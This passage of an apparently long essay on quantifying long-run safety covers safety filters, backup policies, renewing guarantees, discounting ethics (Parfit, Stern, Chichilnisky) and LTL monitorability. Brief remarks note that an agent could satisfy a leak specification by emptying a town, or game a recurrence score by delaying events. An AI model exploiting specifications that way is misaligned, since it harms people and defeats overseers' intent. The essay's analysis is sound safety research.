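Control engineers have the same problem with vehicles and robots, which often plan only a few seconds ahead. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres a second towards a wall 100 metres away, and braking slows it by 6 metres a second every second. It needs 5 seconds and 75 metres to stop. If it doesn't brake, it covers 90 metres in 3 seconds, so it passes a 3-second safety check. But it is then 10 metres from the wall and will crash even if it brakes.

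The usual remedy is to restrict how a plan may end. When braking is the backup, *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) requires a horizon longer than the stopping time under maximum braking, so that each plan can end with the vehicle safely at rest. More generally, the plan has to end in a terminal set, a set of safe states in which some policy can keep the system indefinitely. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) defines a backup policy as one that keeps the system in this set and can bring it there from a surrounding region within a fixed time without passing through an unsafe state.

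A safety filter applies this rule while the system runs. In the version that *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes, the filter lets the controller's chosen action through if a safe path to the terminal set would remain afterwards, and otherwise changes the action as little as possible. The terminal set can be small, because the planning extends the region from which the system can reach it. If the model is accurate, checking T steps is enough to keep the system safe forever:

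1. At the start there is a T-step plan that stays safe and ends in the terminal set.
2. The system carries out the first step. The other T − 1 steps of the plan still lead to the terminal set.
3. Adding one step of the backup policy, which stays in the set, gives a new T-step plan that is also safe.

Repeating the argument gives a safe plan at every later step, a property that engineers call recursive feasibility.

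No weaker end condition would give complete safety. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) considers the largest set of safe states within which some policy can keep the system. It proves that from any state outside this set, no policy based on the current state alone stays safe for all time with probability 1. If a period ends outside the set, some risk of a later violation therefore remains, even if no violation occurred during the period.

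The drawback is that this remedy again requires a guarantee over an infinite horizon. A terminal set is safe if G p has probability 1 from there under the backup policy, and no such set exists under a persistent hazard. The pump has no safe terminal set unless the operator can switch it off and a stopped pump does no harm. Stopping is a good backup for a car on an empty road but not for an aircraft in flight.

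Changing surroundings cause a second difficulty. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a robot's terminal set depends on the obstacles around it, so a set computed for one building may be wrong in another. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) deals with robots that have information only about what their sensors currently detect. It uses a finite horizon because a longer guarantee would need strong assumptions about surroundings the robot has not yet observed, and it accepts that a plan that passes now may have no safe successor after the next sensor reading. It also notes that engineers often leave out the end condition when a terminal set is hard to compute, because their controllers work well without it. Their experience is reasonable evidence about robots that replan many times a second, but weak evidence about rare catastrophes,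 which engineers can't learn from by trial and error.

Safeguarded AI also relied on backups. The 2024 thesis and the 2025 call both ask for a backup policy that takes over when verification of the main policy fails. The backup would perform less well but have stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a similar backup for self-driving cars, which would meet fewer requirements but rely on weaker assumptions about the traffic. A backup is useful only if it takes over while the system can still reach safety, so proofs about the backup alone are not enough. Ammann proposes certifying the main controller, the monitor and the backup controller as one system, which would also cover the moment of the switch.

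### Renewing a guarantee

If no state is safe forever, a designer can set a weaker requirement, for example that each period end in a state from which the backup policy has at least a 99% chance of getting through the next period. The guarantee then has to be renewed every period, and the risks add up.

Suppose a regulator licenses a plant one year at a time, and each year the operator proves that the plant, having been safe so far, has a 99% chance of another safe year. The chance of 100 safe years is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

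Without either condition, a 99% chance of safety in each year barely constrains the chance of safety over the century. If a plant fails exactly once, in a random year out of the hundred, each year is safe with probability 0.99 and the century is safe with probability 0. If instead 1% of plants have a flaw that causes a failure every year and the rest never fail, each year is again safe with probability 0.99, and the century is also safe with probability 0.99.

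A regulator who wants a 99% chance of no violation over a century has to demand about 99.99% for each year. To get 99% over all time, she could allow a risk of 0.5% in the first year and halve the risk every year after that, since these risks add up to 1%. This schedule meets the earlier condition that the yearly hazards must have a finite sum, but few real plants become safer at that rate.

Defenders of a fixed horizon can reply that the regulator decides each year whether to renew the licence, while the 37% figure is based on her renewing it every year on the same terms. She could instead refuse when the evidence gets worse, or raise the standard as the technology improves. An unlimited guarantee issued in year 1 would make no use of what she learns later. I find this convincing for a plant that its owner can shut down safely, but much less so for a system that nobody can withdraw once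 it is running.

### Choosing T

With any single horizon T, a violation counts fully up to year T and not at all after it. Policy B has a 0.11 chance of a violation in year 100, so it scores 1 if T is 99 and 0.89 if T is 100. Some systems have a natural horizon, such as the length of a space mission or the term of a licence, but a civilisation or a widely used AI system does not.

The discount factor is no less arbitrary than a fixed horizon T. If λ is the chance that the owner keeps the system for another year, as in the earlier argument for discounting, the discounted score of G p is a finite-horizon score with a random horizon. A fixed T is at least easier to explain to the people it affects, who may have firm views about a 30-year horizon but none about a λ of 0.97.

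A designer can make the cutoff at the horizon less abrupt by using several horizons. She might require a probability of avoiding a violation of at least 0.9999 for one year, 0.99 for ten years and 0.9 for a hundred. Policy A, with its 0.10 chance of a violation in year 1, fails the one-year and ten-year requirements. B fails only the hundred-year requirement, and C, with a hazard of 0.1% a year, fails only the one-year requirement. The requirements rule out all three policies without ranking them.

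She can also report the whole curve of Pr(N > T) against T. The five policies that share a discounted score of 0.90 have very different curves:

| Risk of a first violation | T = 10 | T = 30 | T = 60 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain in year 76 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% in year 53, otherwise none | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 20% in year 23, otherwise none | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 10% at once, otherwise none | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
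| 0.34% in every year not yet violated | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 |

From the curve, an insurer can read the risk in the first decade, and an engineer can read the date by which the system will probably have failed. The curve also gives the satisfaction probability, which is its limit.

Sometimes the curve settles a ranking on its own. For any bounded utility u that depends only on the year of the first violation,

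E[u(N)] = u(1) + [u(2) − u(1)] × Pr(N > 1) + [u(3) − u(2)] × Pr(N > 2) + …,

plus a last term for any extra value of never having a violation, multiplied by the satisfaction probability. If a later violation is never worse than an earlier one, none of the differences is negative. A policy whose curve is at least as high at every T is therefore at least as good for every such evaluator, whatever her attitude to delay. C's curve is above D's at every T, so C is at least as good as D, and strictly better for anyone who sees any advantage in a finite delay.

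In the table, however, every pair of curves crosses, so choosing between those policies requires weighting the horizons. Discounting gives horizon T the weight (1 − λ)λᵀ, a fixed horizon puts all the weight on one T, and the satisfaction probability puts all the weight on the limit as T → ∞. Which weights an evaluator should use depends on whether a later violation is less bad than an earlier one, and by how much.

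## Whether a later violation is a lesser one

Suppose a store of radioactive waste is certain to leak once, and the leak will kill one person. The satisfaction probability of "the store never leaks" is 0 whether the leak comes in year 1 or year 100. With λ = 0.97, the discounted score is 0.03 for the early leak and 0.95 for the late one. With a 50-year horizon, the scores are 0 and 1. Anyone who defends the late leak's higher scores on ethical grounds needs a reason to mind the later death less. One such reason is pure time preference. People often confuse it with three others, which are like the engineer's reasons for being less troubled by a later bug. First, the store does its job for another 99 years, and those years have value. Second, the harm may be preventable or repairable by year 100, for example if doctors can cure radiation sickness. Third, there may be nobody living near the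 store by then.

Only pure time preference is about time itself. The other three concern facts that tend to change as time passes.

The value function that most economists use keeps the four reasons apart. As Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, sets it out, the value of a history is the sum (strictly an integral) over all times t of

Δ(t) × N(t) × u(c(t)),

where N(t) is the number of people alive, u(c(t)) is the well-being each of them gets from consumption, and Δ(t) is the weight of time t. The empty town belongs in N(t), and the cure and the safe years belong in well-being. Only Δ(t) expresses pure time preference, and it can be 1 at every time.

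A designer can also separate the reasons in a temporal-logic specification. Suppose the store has a 0.10 chance of leaking, and each year researchers have a 0.02 chance of finding a cure if they don't already have one. The formula G(leak → cure) is false only if a leak happens before there is a cure. If the possible leak is in year 1, the satisfaction probability is 0.90. If it is in year 100, the chance that researchers have found no cure in the preceding 99 years is 0.98⁹⁹, or 0.135, so the satisfaction probability is 1 − 0.10 × 0.135, or 0.986. The satisfaction probability is therefore higher for the later leak, even without discounting.

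The formula for absence is G(inhabited → no leak). Giving this formula to an agent with any influence over the town is risky, because the agent can satisfy it by emptying the town. Safe years are harder to include, because a formula is only true or false of a trace. No single formula can give 99 safe years more credit than 98, so the designer has to add a reward for each safe year as a second objective.

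Modelling these facts also shows when they make a later violation a greater concern. Casks corrode, towns grow, and people forget where they buried things. A later leak may then be more likely or more deadly than an early one, which a λ below 1 would hide.

### The case against pure time preference

The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick held that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness from an impartial point of view. The economist Frank Ramsey wrote in 1928 that favouring earlier generations over later ones comes from a weak imagination. Most moral philosophers who have written on the question agree, and Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, points out that they include critics of utilitarianism such as John Rawls.

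Parfit gives the fullest version of the argument in *Energy Policy and the Further Future*. Economists usually state a discount rate δ, which corresponds to λ = 1/(1 + δ), so 5% a year means a λ of about 0.952. At that rate, one death next year counts for as much as about 285 million deaths in 400 years. (Parfit puts the figure at over a billion, but the argument doesn't depend on the difference.) Parfit argues that this ratio can't be justified by saying that a cure will probably exist in 400 years, because that makes the deaths less likely, and any that do occur are as bad as deaths now. He also compares time with space, noting that nobody proposes to discount harms at n percent per yard even though we usually live near the people to whom we owe most.

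Parfit also makes a practical objection: a discount rate that stands in for other reasons stays in use after those reasons no longer apply. Suppose a policy may cause genetic deformities, and the government plans to compensate the victims. Compensation due in twenty years requires less money today, because the money can earn interest until then. If the government later finds that it cannot identify the victims and will pay nothing, this reason for discounting no longer applies. An analyst who had expressed it as a discount rate might not notice, and would keep giving the later deformities less weight.

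The philosopher John Broome also objects that pure time preference makes value depend on the date of the judgement. A discounter living before Caesar's wars could have rated them worse than the two World Wars because the World Wars were two thousand years further in the future. We would find that ranking absurd, and the discounter could have foreseen our reaction.

These arguments support giving a death the same weight in every year, as the undiscounted score does. They also apply to the earlier question about the judge who knowingly punishes an innocent person after thirty years on the bench. Thirty years of just verdicts are worth something, but they don't help the person punished, and the wrong is as bad as it would have been in the first week. The arguments don't support ignoring 99 good years before a violation, however, because the people who live in those years count equally too.

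### Discounting as a chance of survival

Parfit accepts what he calls a probabilistic discount rate, which gives less weight to predictions that are more likely to be false. But in a 1992 paper with the economist Tyler Cowen, he objects to discounting for time "rather than" for probability. In *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, Mintz-Woo (2019) replies that this is a false choice, since a discount rate can express a probability that changes with time.

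The best-known example is the Stern Review, the 2006 report on the economics of climate change that Nicholas Stern led for the British government. As Mogensen explains, Stern rejected pure time preference and discounted welfare by 0.1% a year only to account for the risk that humanity becomes extinct for reasons unrelated to climate policy. This gives welfare a century from now a weight of 0.90, which implies an extinction risk of about 10% over the century. The economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%, which gives a weight of 0.23. After 500 years, the weights are 0.61 at Stern's rate and 0.0006 at Nordhaus's.

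For G p, people's chance of survival works like the earlier chance that an owner keeps the system for another year. If it is λ a year, whatever the system does, a first violation in year N finds somebody there to harm with probability λᴺ, so

1 − E[λᴺ] = the probability that no violation ever harms anyone.

The left side is the discounted score of G p in a model without extinction, and the right side is the undiscounted satisfaction probability of G(inhabited → p) in a model with it. At λ = 0.999, which is about Stern's rate, policy C's score of 0.50 then means that violation and extinction are about equally likely to come first. An evaluator can therefore use the discounted score to break the tie between C and D without having any time preference.

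Mintz-Woo gives two conditions for using a discount rate in this way. The event must come from outside the model, and once it has happened, the outcome must have the same value whichever policy people chose. An asteroid that kills everyone meets both conditions in a model of climate policy. A plague that kills a fraction of the population does not, because earlier policies affect how many people are alive to catch it.

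Under these conditions, the rate depends on the decision. In a sample calculation for climate policy, Mintz-Woo keeps Stern's 0.1% for extinction and adds 0.01% for the chance that humanity leaves Earth and 0.01% for the chance that people stay but are shielded from the climate, perhaps under domes, for a total of 0.12%. For the waste store, the relevant risk would be that the nearby town empties, which could easily be ten times higher. If the possible violation is human extinction caused by the system, its risk depends on the policy, so it belongs in the model and cannot be part of λ.

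Broome would prefer analysts to list every possible outcome with its probability and value. Mintz-Woo agrees that this would be ideal, but points out that analysts who use a discount rate don't have to put a value on human extinction. They only have to assume that its value is the same under every policy.

An analyst who does both counts the same risk twice. Suppose the world model already includes a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction, and the analyst also sets λ to 0.999. The model gives a violation in year n a factor of 0.999ⁿ, since people must survive until then, and the discount multiplies it by 0.999ⁿ again. The effective rate is about 0.2%, and the extra 0.1% amounts to pure time preference that nobody chose. It can reverse a decision between two kinds of cask:

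| Chance of a leak if people survive | Chance of harm, extinction counted once | Extinction counted twice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in year 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 20% in year 500 | 0.121 | 0.074 |

Double counting makes the casks that may leak in year 1 look worse than the others, although they are safer. Mintz-Woo warns of this error and argues that existing climate-economy models avoid it because they leave out the events that a survival discount covers. The more of these events a model includes, the smaller its survival discount should be. A verifier that uses the comprehensive world model of the guaranteed-safe AI proposal should therefore not add Stern's 0.1% discount.

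### Caring more about people close to us

People can care less about distant generations without thinking that those generations matter less. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about other people, but he doesn't believe that she has a higher moral status. He argues that a generation may likewise favour its children over its grandchildren, and its grandchildren over later descendants, because each later generation is less closely related to it. Stern himself called this the only ethical argument for pure time preference that has some force.

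Parfit had two objections. The first is that concern for relatives should level off, because we owe something to strangers and shouldn't give our remote descendants less than that. With a constant λ below 1, the weight instead keeps falling towards zero. The second is that special relationships don't matter when we inflict grave harms. If a government expects fallout from its nuclear tests to kill several people, it shouldn't move the tests to the Indian Ocean so that the dead will be foreigners.

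Mogensen rejects the second objection. Many people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, but the case against doing so is much stronger if the one is your own child. He accepts that the weight must level off, which rules out, for example, using Nordhaus's 1.5% a year for people living 500 years from now. That would mean caring more about one of us than about 1,710 strangers alive today, which he finds excessive.

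A weight that levels off leads a society to change its plans as time passes, even if it learns nothing new. Economists call this effect dynamic inconsistency, and both Parfit's critics and his defenders recognise it. Mogensen doesn't think it is a serious fault in a society, because different people, with different children, make the later plan.

The argument also applies only to one's own descendants. A citizen of a rich country may be equally unrelated to the present and future inhabitants of a poor one, and so has no kinship reason to favour the present ones. The discount rate also varies from person to person, since each has different relatives. Mogensen thinks these limits largely disappear when humanity decides as a whole, as in climate policy, because the next generation consists of our children collectively. The limits remain for a nuclear plant or a robot. For example, a plant owner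 whose grandchildren live elsewhere can't use kinship to discount a leak that would harm the neighbours' grandchildren.

Parfit's objection about grave harms is still the more important one for safety specifications, even if it fails as a general rule, because many specifications protect people from harm by a system they never agreed to live with. Simon Caney's Scope Restricted View, which Mogensen mentions, would rule out discounting violations of human rights but allow discounting other burdens and benefits. On that view, later violations of "the plant never poisons anyone" should not be discounted, while later violations of "the plant never interrupts the supply" could be.

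### What the theorems on infinite streams require

Some economists defend discounting without saying anything about whom we care for. They argue that reasonable conditions on a ranking of infinite futures make it favour earlier benefits. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, proved that simple postulates imply impatience for at least some broad classes of consumption plans. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists five postulates for a planner who ranks infinite streams:

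- Continuity: a slight change in a stream changes its value only slightly.
- Sensitivity: changing only the first year can change the value.
- Non-complementarity: the ranking of two options for the first year doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of two futures doesn't depend on the first year.
- Stationarity: putting the same first year in front of two streams doesn't change which is better.
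- Boundedness: some stream is at least as good as every other, and some stream is at least as bad.

It is easiest to see why these conditions lead to impatience when the value of a stream is a weighted sum of yearly values. Sensitivity gives the first year some weight. Stationarity makes each year's weight the same multiple β of the previous year's. If β were 1 or more, a small improvement in every year would add up to an infinite gain, which boundedness rules out. So β is below 1 and acts as a discount factor.

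HET Website also gives sensitivity an ethical interpretation. Without a discount, a planner might starve the first generation to secure a tiny gain for every later one, since infinitely many tiny gains outweigh any finite loss. Parfit replies that we should then directly limit what a generation has to sacrifice. A discount rate is a poor substitute, since it would also favor preventing a minor catastrophe soon over a major one later, even when both take the same resources to prevent.

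Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, explored the same question with several sets of axioms and two meanings of continuity. In one, two streams are close if the largest difference between them in any single year is small. In the other, called the product topology, they are close if they nearly agree over a long enough beginning. The best-known result to come out of this work is an impossibility. Suppose each year's utility can be any number from 0 to 1. Then no complete ranking of streams can satisfy all three of these conditions:

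- Equal treatment: swapping the utilities of two years leaves a stream exactly as good.
- The Pareto principle: a stream that is better in some year and worse in none is better overall.
- Continuity, with closeness measured by the largest difference in any year.

To test the measures of safety against these assumptions, let a year have the value 1 if p holds and 0 if it doesn't. Any two different streams then differ by 1 in some year, so every measure is continuous in the largest-difference sense. The table therefore uses the product topology for continuity. It covers stationarity only for a safe first year.

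| Assumption | G p, undiscounted | GF p or FG p, undiscounted | G p, discounted | G p, fixed horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | no | no | yes | yes |
| Sensitivity | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Non-complementarity | no | yes | no | no |
| Stationarity | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Boundedness | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Equal treatment | yes | yes | no | no |
| Pareto principle | no | no | no | no |

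The 0-or-1 utility of G p fails continuity because a trace that first fails in year one million agrees with a perfectly safe trace for 999,999 years, yet postponing the failure never raises its value above 0. It fails non-complementarity because a violation in the first year makes all futures equally bad, whereas their values differ after a safe first year. Koopmans's theorem therefore doesn't apply to this utility. Diamond's result doesn't rule it out either, because it violates the Pareto principle, as further good years add nothing after one violation.

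The discounted score of G p also fails non-complementarity, for the same reason, so its defenders can't rely on Koopmans's theorem. A discounted sum of good years, which includes good years after a failure, satisfies all five of his postulates.

A weaker assumption is enough if we look only at the date of the first violation. The following derivation uses stationarity for lotteries over dates. Let u(n) be the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility of a first violation in year n, and u(∞) the utility of no violation. Suppose that putting one more safe year in front of every history never changes the ranking of any lotteries. Then u(n + 1) ranks them exactly as u(n) does. Since such a utility is unique apart from its zero point and unit, there are numbers a and b, with b above 0, such that

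u(n + 1) = a + b × u(n).

A history without violations is the same after we add a safe year, so if u(∞) is finite, u(∞) = a + b × u(∞). Subtracting one equation from the other gives

u(∞) − u(n + 1) = b × [u(∞) − u(n)].

If b is below 1, the loss from a violation shrinks by the same factor every year, which gives the discounted score with λ = b. If b is 1, the loss is the same at every date, which gives the satisfaction probability. If b is above 1, an earlier violation is better than a later one, which is implausible. A fixed horizon doesn't appear because it breaks stationarity. With T = 100, a violation in year 101 is better than one in year 100, but if both are delayed by one safe year, to 102 and 101, both score 1. Counting safe years without a discount also satisfies stationarity, with a and b both equal to 1, but it makes u(∞) infinite.

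Someone who accepts stationarity and gives "no violation" a finite utility therefore has only two serious options, b below 1 and b equal to 1. Continuity rules out the second, because it requires a late enough violation to be almost as good as none. But in this setting, continuity is close to being the claim in dispute. A person who thinks that a promise never to poison anyone is worth more than a promise to poison someone only in a trillion years has no reason to accept continuity.

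The derivation also doesn't explain why an evaluator has a b below 1. The reason could be pure time preference, a yearly chance of extinction, or a declining value for additional safe years. Stationarity is also doubtful as a description of how people discount. Chichilnisky, in *What Is Sustainable Development?*, reports tentative evidence that people discount at 15% a year or more over periods up to about five years, at 5% over thirty to fifty years, and at about 2% over a century.

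### Dictatorships of the present and the future

Chichilnisky (1996), in *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, proposes two axioms for ranking infinite utility streams. They leave open how much the future should count but exclude both extremes.

- The ranking is a dictatorship of the present if, in every such case, there is a year after which we can replace the rest of both streams with anything at all and α still ranks above β.
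- It is a dictatorship of the future if, in every such case, we can replace any finite beginning of both streams with anything at all and α still ranks above β.

Her axioms rule out both dictatorships. She also requires the ranking to be complete and to place a stream higher whenever any generation in it becomes better off. Discounted sums fail because they are dictatorships of the present, however small the discount rate. Long-run averages fail because they are dictatorships of the future, and the overtaking criterion fails because it leaves some streams unranked.

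Her definitions also classify the measures of safety. The derivation below applies them to the value that each measure gives to a single trace.

Discounted scores are dictatorships of the present. If every operator has a discount factor of at most λ, changing a trace after step K changes its value by at most λᴷ. When α has a higher value than β, we can choose K large enough that 2λᴷ is smaller than the gap, so no changes after step K can close it. A fixed horizon is also a dictatorship of the present, because nothing after year T affects the score.

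The undiscounted scores of GF p and FG p are dictatorships of the future, because these are tail properties.

The undiscounted score of G p is neither a dictatorship of the present nor a dictatorship of the future. Suppose α is always safe and β is not. Adding a violation to α lowers its value to 0, so α no longer ranks above β. This happens whether the violation comes in year one million, which rules out a dictatorship of the present, or in year 1, which rules out a dictatorship of the future. The same is true of F p, because a single success in any year satisfies it.

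This is an advantage of "always safe" over the other measures, but it has two limitations. The score still fails Chichilnisky's requirement that the ranking rise with every improvement, since no improvement after a violation can raise the score. The result also concerns single traces, and a policy produces many. Policies whose yearly hazards have an infinite sum all score 0, so the near future has no influence on their scores, even though it does affect the value of a single trace.

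### A weighted sum of the two scores

Chichilnisky proves that some rankings do satisfy her axioms. Her example adds a discounted sum to a term that depends only on the long run:

W(α) = λ₁α₁ + λ₂α₂ + λ₃α₃ + … + φ(α).

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on are positive and have a finite sum, and φ(α) is proportional to the limit of the stream whenever that limit exists. The discounted sum alone would be a dictatorship of the present, and φ alone would be a dictatorship of the future, but their total is neither. She also proves that every continuous ranking that satisfies the axioms has this general form if the rate at which it trades one generation's utility for another's doesn't depend on how well off the two generations are.

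A designer can combine the two safety scores in the same way, giving a weight θ between 0 and 1 to the satisfaction probability:

M = (1 − θ) × E[1 − λᴺ] + θ × Pr(no violation ever).

M is exactly a criterion of Chichilnisky's kind when each year has a value of 1 if the system has not yet violated p and 0 if it has. The earlier formula for the weighted average of deadlines shows that the discounted part of M is a discounted sum of these values. The limit of the values is 1 if the system never violates p and 0 otherwise, so the expected value of the limit is the satisfaction probability.

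The satisfaction probability corresponds to φ, which is a dictatorship of the future, yet "always safe" is not such a dictatorship. In Chichilnisky's streams, one generation can be badly off while all later ones do well. A safety record can't recover like that, because after a violation in year 3 it stays violated in year 4 and every year after. The limit of the record therefore depends on every year.

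With θ = 0.1, a violation in the very distant future scores just under 0.9 and no violation scores 1. M separates policies C and D through its discounted part, and still gives some credit for permanent safety. But it breaks continuity in the product topology, since there is a jump of θ between a very late violation and none. (Chichilnisky's own continuity condition uses the largest difference in any year, which allows the jump.)

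Mixed criteria can also leave an agent with no best plan. Chichilnisky considers a society that lives off a renewable resource and shows that, with a constant discount rate, her criterion has no optimal path. The society always gains by consuming more now and delaying its move to the best sustainable state by another year, but it loses the long-run benefit if it never moves. An optimal path exists only if the discount rate falls towards zero.

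The axioms don't determine θ, but Parfit's point about strangers suggests one way to choose it. Suppose an evaluator gives the welfare of a stranger a fraction s of the weight she gives her own child's, and her concern for descendants falls towards s as they become more distant. If the extra concern shrinks by a factor of λ each year, a harm in year n has the weight

s + (1 − s) × λⁿ.

Subtracting the expected weight of the first violation from 1 gives

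1 − s × Pr(a violation ever happens) − (1 − s) × E[λᴺ],

which is M with θ = s. An evaluator who gives strangers a fifth of the weight she gives her own child would therefore set θ to 0.2.

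## What finite observation can establish

The scores also differ in how much they depend on what nobody can ever check. A plant that has run safely for a century could still fail next year, so no record of its operation can show that "always safe" is true. The undiscounted score still gives a trace no credit unless it is safe forever, and one objection to this is that a score should reward only what somebody could confirm.

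### Verdicts from a finite record

In *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) study a version of LTL for monitoring a system while it runs. Given the beginning of a trace, a formula is "true" if every continuation satisfies it, "false" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise.

| Formula | Can a finite record show that it is true? | Can a finite record show that it is false? |
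|---|---|---|
| G p | no | yes, by one failure of p |
| F p | yes, by one occurrence of p | no |
| GF p | no | no |
| FG p | no | no |

No finite observation can decide whether GF p or FG p holds, because p could still hold at every later step or at none.

No finite observation can show that a liveness property is violated, but a finite observation can confirm some liveness properties. For example, a single occurrence of p confirms F p. Amjad and colleagues call a property a "guarantee property" if some finite beginning confirms it whenever it is true. F p is both a liveness property and a guarantee property, while GF p is a liveness property but not a guarantee property. People sometimes say that nobody can ever see a liveness property satisfied. This confusion may arise because the informal idea that "something good eventually happens" fits both definitions.

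Two undecided formulas can also combine into a decided one. The formula "GF p or FG ¬p" is true of every trace, since p either keeps recurring or stops for good, so the answer is "true" before any observation.

The three scores differ in how much they can still vary after a safe record. The next table gives the values that a trace can still take for G p, with λ = 0.97 for the discounted score.

| Safe years so far | Undiscounted | Discounted | 50-year horizon |
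|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 or 1 | 0.28 to 1 | 0 or 1 |
| 50 | 0 or 1 | 0.79 to 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0 or 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 1 |

As long as the system remains safe, a finite record cannot determine the discounted value exactly, but a long enough record bounds it to within any margin we choose. Nakagawa and Hasuo's event horizon is based on this idea.

### Monitorability

Computer scientists who build monitors for running systems have tried to define which properties are worth monitoring. Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks (2006) called a property monitorable after a given record if some finite continuation would settle it as true or false. Andreas Bauer, Martin Leucker and Christian Schallhart (2011) required such a continuation to exist after every record. In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2010), Bauer applies the stricter definition to all properties that a finite automaton can check.

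The property "p holds at the first step, and q holds infinitely often" is monitorable at the start under Pnueli and Zaks's definition, but not monitorable under the stricter one. Before the system starts, a verdict is still possible, because the property is false if p fails at the first step. If p holds there, no later finite record can determine whether the property holds.

G p and F p are monitorable under both definitions, while GF p and FG p are monitorable under neither. But monitoring a monitorable property may never produce a verdict. "p always holds, and q holds infinitely often" is monitorable because p could fail at any time, which would show that the property is false. If p never fails, the monitor never reaches a verdict, whether or not q holds infinitely often. Monitorability is therefore too weak a test for someone who wants to reward only what people can confirm.

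If she goes further and requires that every trace have a finite beginning that decides whether it satisfies the property, she commits herself to a fixed horizon, a single step H by which every trace has been decided. The undecided beginnings form a tree in which each one branches into its undecided one-step continuations. Each has only finitely many, because there are only finitely many combinations of facts. If the tree contained arbitrarily long beginnings, then by Kőnig's lemma it would contain an infinite branch. That branch would be a trace that is never decided, which contradicts the requirement.

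*An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) treats monitorability as a spectrum, in which fewer properties are monitorable as the guarantees required of the monitor get stronger. If the only requirement is that a monitor never give a wrong verdict, every property is monitorable, since a monitor that never gives a verdict meets it.

Designers can often make a property easier to monitor by adding a deadline, because one late response then refutes it. Research on monitorability in logics that measure real time is very new. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026) dates the first work to 2025 and uses a response within a set time as its example of what untimed logics leave out.

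### A trace with doubling waits

Deadlines also show how little GF p requires. The earlier trace, in which p holds only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, satisfies GF p. But the wait for the next occurrence of p keeps doubling, and just after step 1,024 it is more than a thousand steps.

A bounded version of the property is G≤T F≤k p, which means that from every step up to T, p occurs within k steps. With k = 10, it is true of this trace up to T = 16 and false from T = 17, because at step 17 the next p is 15 steps away. With k = 100 it is true up to T = 128, and with k = 1,000 up to T = 1,024. The k needed grows without bound as T increases, so no single k works for every T.

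Under discounted LTL, the value of GF p is 1 minus the largest penalty for any gap, where λ₁ sets how far ahead a gap matters and λ₂ sets how quickly its penalty grows with its length.

| λ₁ | λ₂ | Value of GF p on the doubling trace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.9999 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.76 |
| 0.9999 | 0.9999 | 0.75 |

If an evaluator becomes more patient about when gaps occur but not about their length, the value falls towards 0, although plain LTL counts the trace as a full success. If both factors approach 1 together, the value stays near 0.76. The gap that starts just after step 2ʲ has a penalty of about y(1 − y), where y = λ^(2ʲ). This is at most 1/4, and when λ is close to 1, some gap has a penalty of at least 0.23.

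As λ goes to 1 and the discounting weakens, the discounted value of each trace approaches the plain truth value for G p and F p, but it may not for GF p. A designer who uses the discounted version of GF p in place of the plain one should check how it treats traces where the waits between occurrences of p keep growing.

### Promptness

A designer may want p to recur without long waits but have no particular deadline in mind. In 2009 Orna Kupferman, Nir Piterman and Moshe Vardi published a logic for this purpose, which adds a "prompt eventually" operator to LTL. A system satisfies a formula with this operator if a single bound k exists such that, on every trace and at all times, the event happens within k steps. The doubling trace therefore fails the prompt version of GF p.

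In a system with m states and no probabilities, GF p implies the prompt version. If a trace went m steps without p, it would visit some state twice during that time. The system could then repeat the loop between the two visits forever without reaching p, so GF p would be false on some trace.

Even when every trace of a system satisfies FG p, there may be no bound k on how long it takes before p holds for good. Suppose p holds in the initial state, and the system can stay there forever or leave after any number of steps. If it leaves, it passes through one state where p fails, and then p holds forever. Every trace satisfies FG p, but the failure can come arbitrarily late.

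With chance, promptness in this strict sense is too much to ask. A server that answers each year with probability 0.9 will eventually make somebody wait 50 years. A more useful question is whether the expected wait can keep growing. In a finite Markov chain that satisfies GF p with probability 1, it can't:

1. From every state that the chain can reach, it must be possible to reach a state where p holds. Otherwise the chain would have a positive probability of entering a state from which p never holds again.
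2. If the chain has m states, the shortest route to p takes at most m steps. Let r be the smallest probability of any of these shortest routes. It is positive because there are only finitely many states.
3. In every block of m steps, the chain therefore reaches p with probability at least r, whatever happened before.
4. The expected wait is then at most m/r, from every state and at every time.

The server's longest wait so far still grows, but slowly, and is likely to be about six years after a million years. In the doubling trace, the longest wait over the same period is more than half a million years.

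The bound m/r can also be too large to guarantee promptness. If a system works in any given year with probability 0.01, the expected wait is 100 years.

The argument assumes a finite chain, which may not describe a system that ages. Suppose p holds in year t with probability 1/t, independently of other years. These probabilities sum to infinity, so p recurs forever with probability 1. The probability that p doesn't hold in any of the m years after year t is t/(t + m). After year 100, there is an even chance of waiting at least another 100 years, and after year 1,000, at least another 1,000. The expected wait is infinite. The process behaves much like the doubling trace, and the undiscounted score for GF p is 1.

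An agent can also produce growing waits on purpose. If it can make p true at any step, a policy that counts steps can follow the doubling trace exactly and score 1. The standard algorithms for known models rule this out because they return finite-memory policies, but the score itself doesn't favor such policies.

### What a safe record says about the probability

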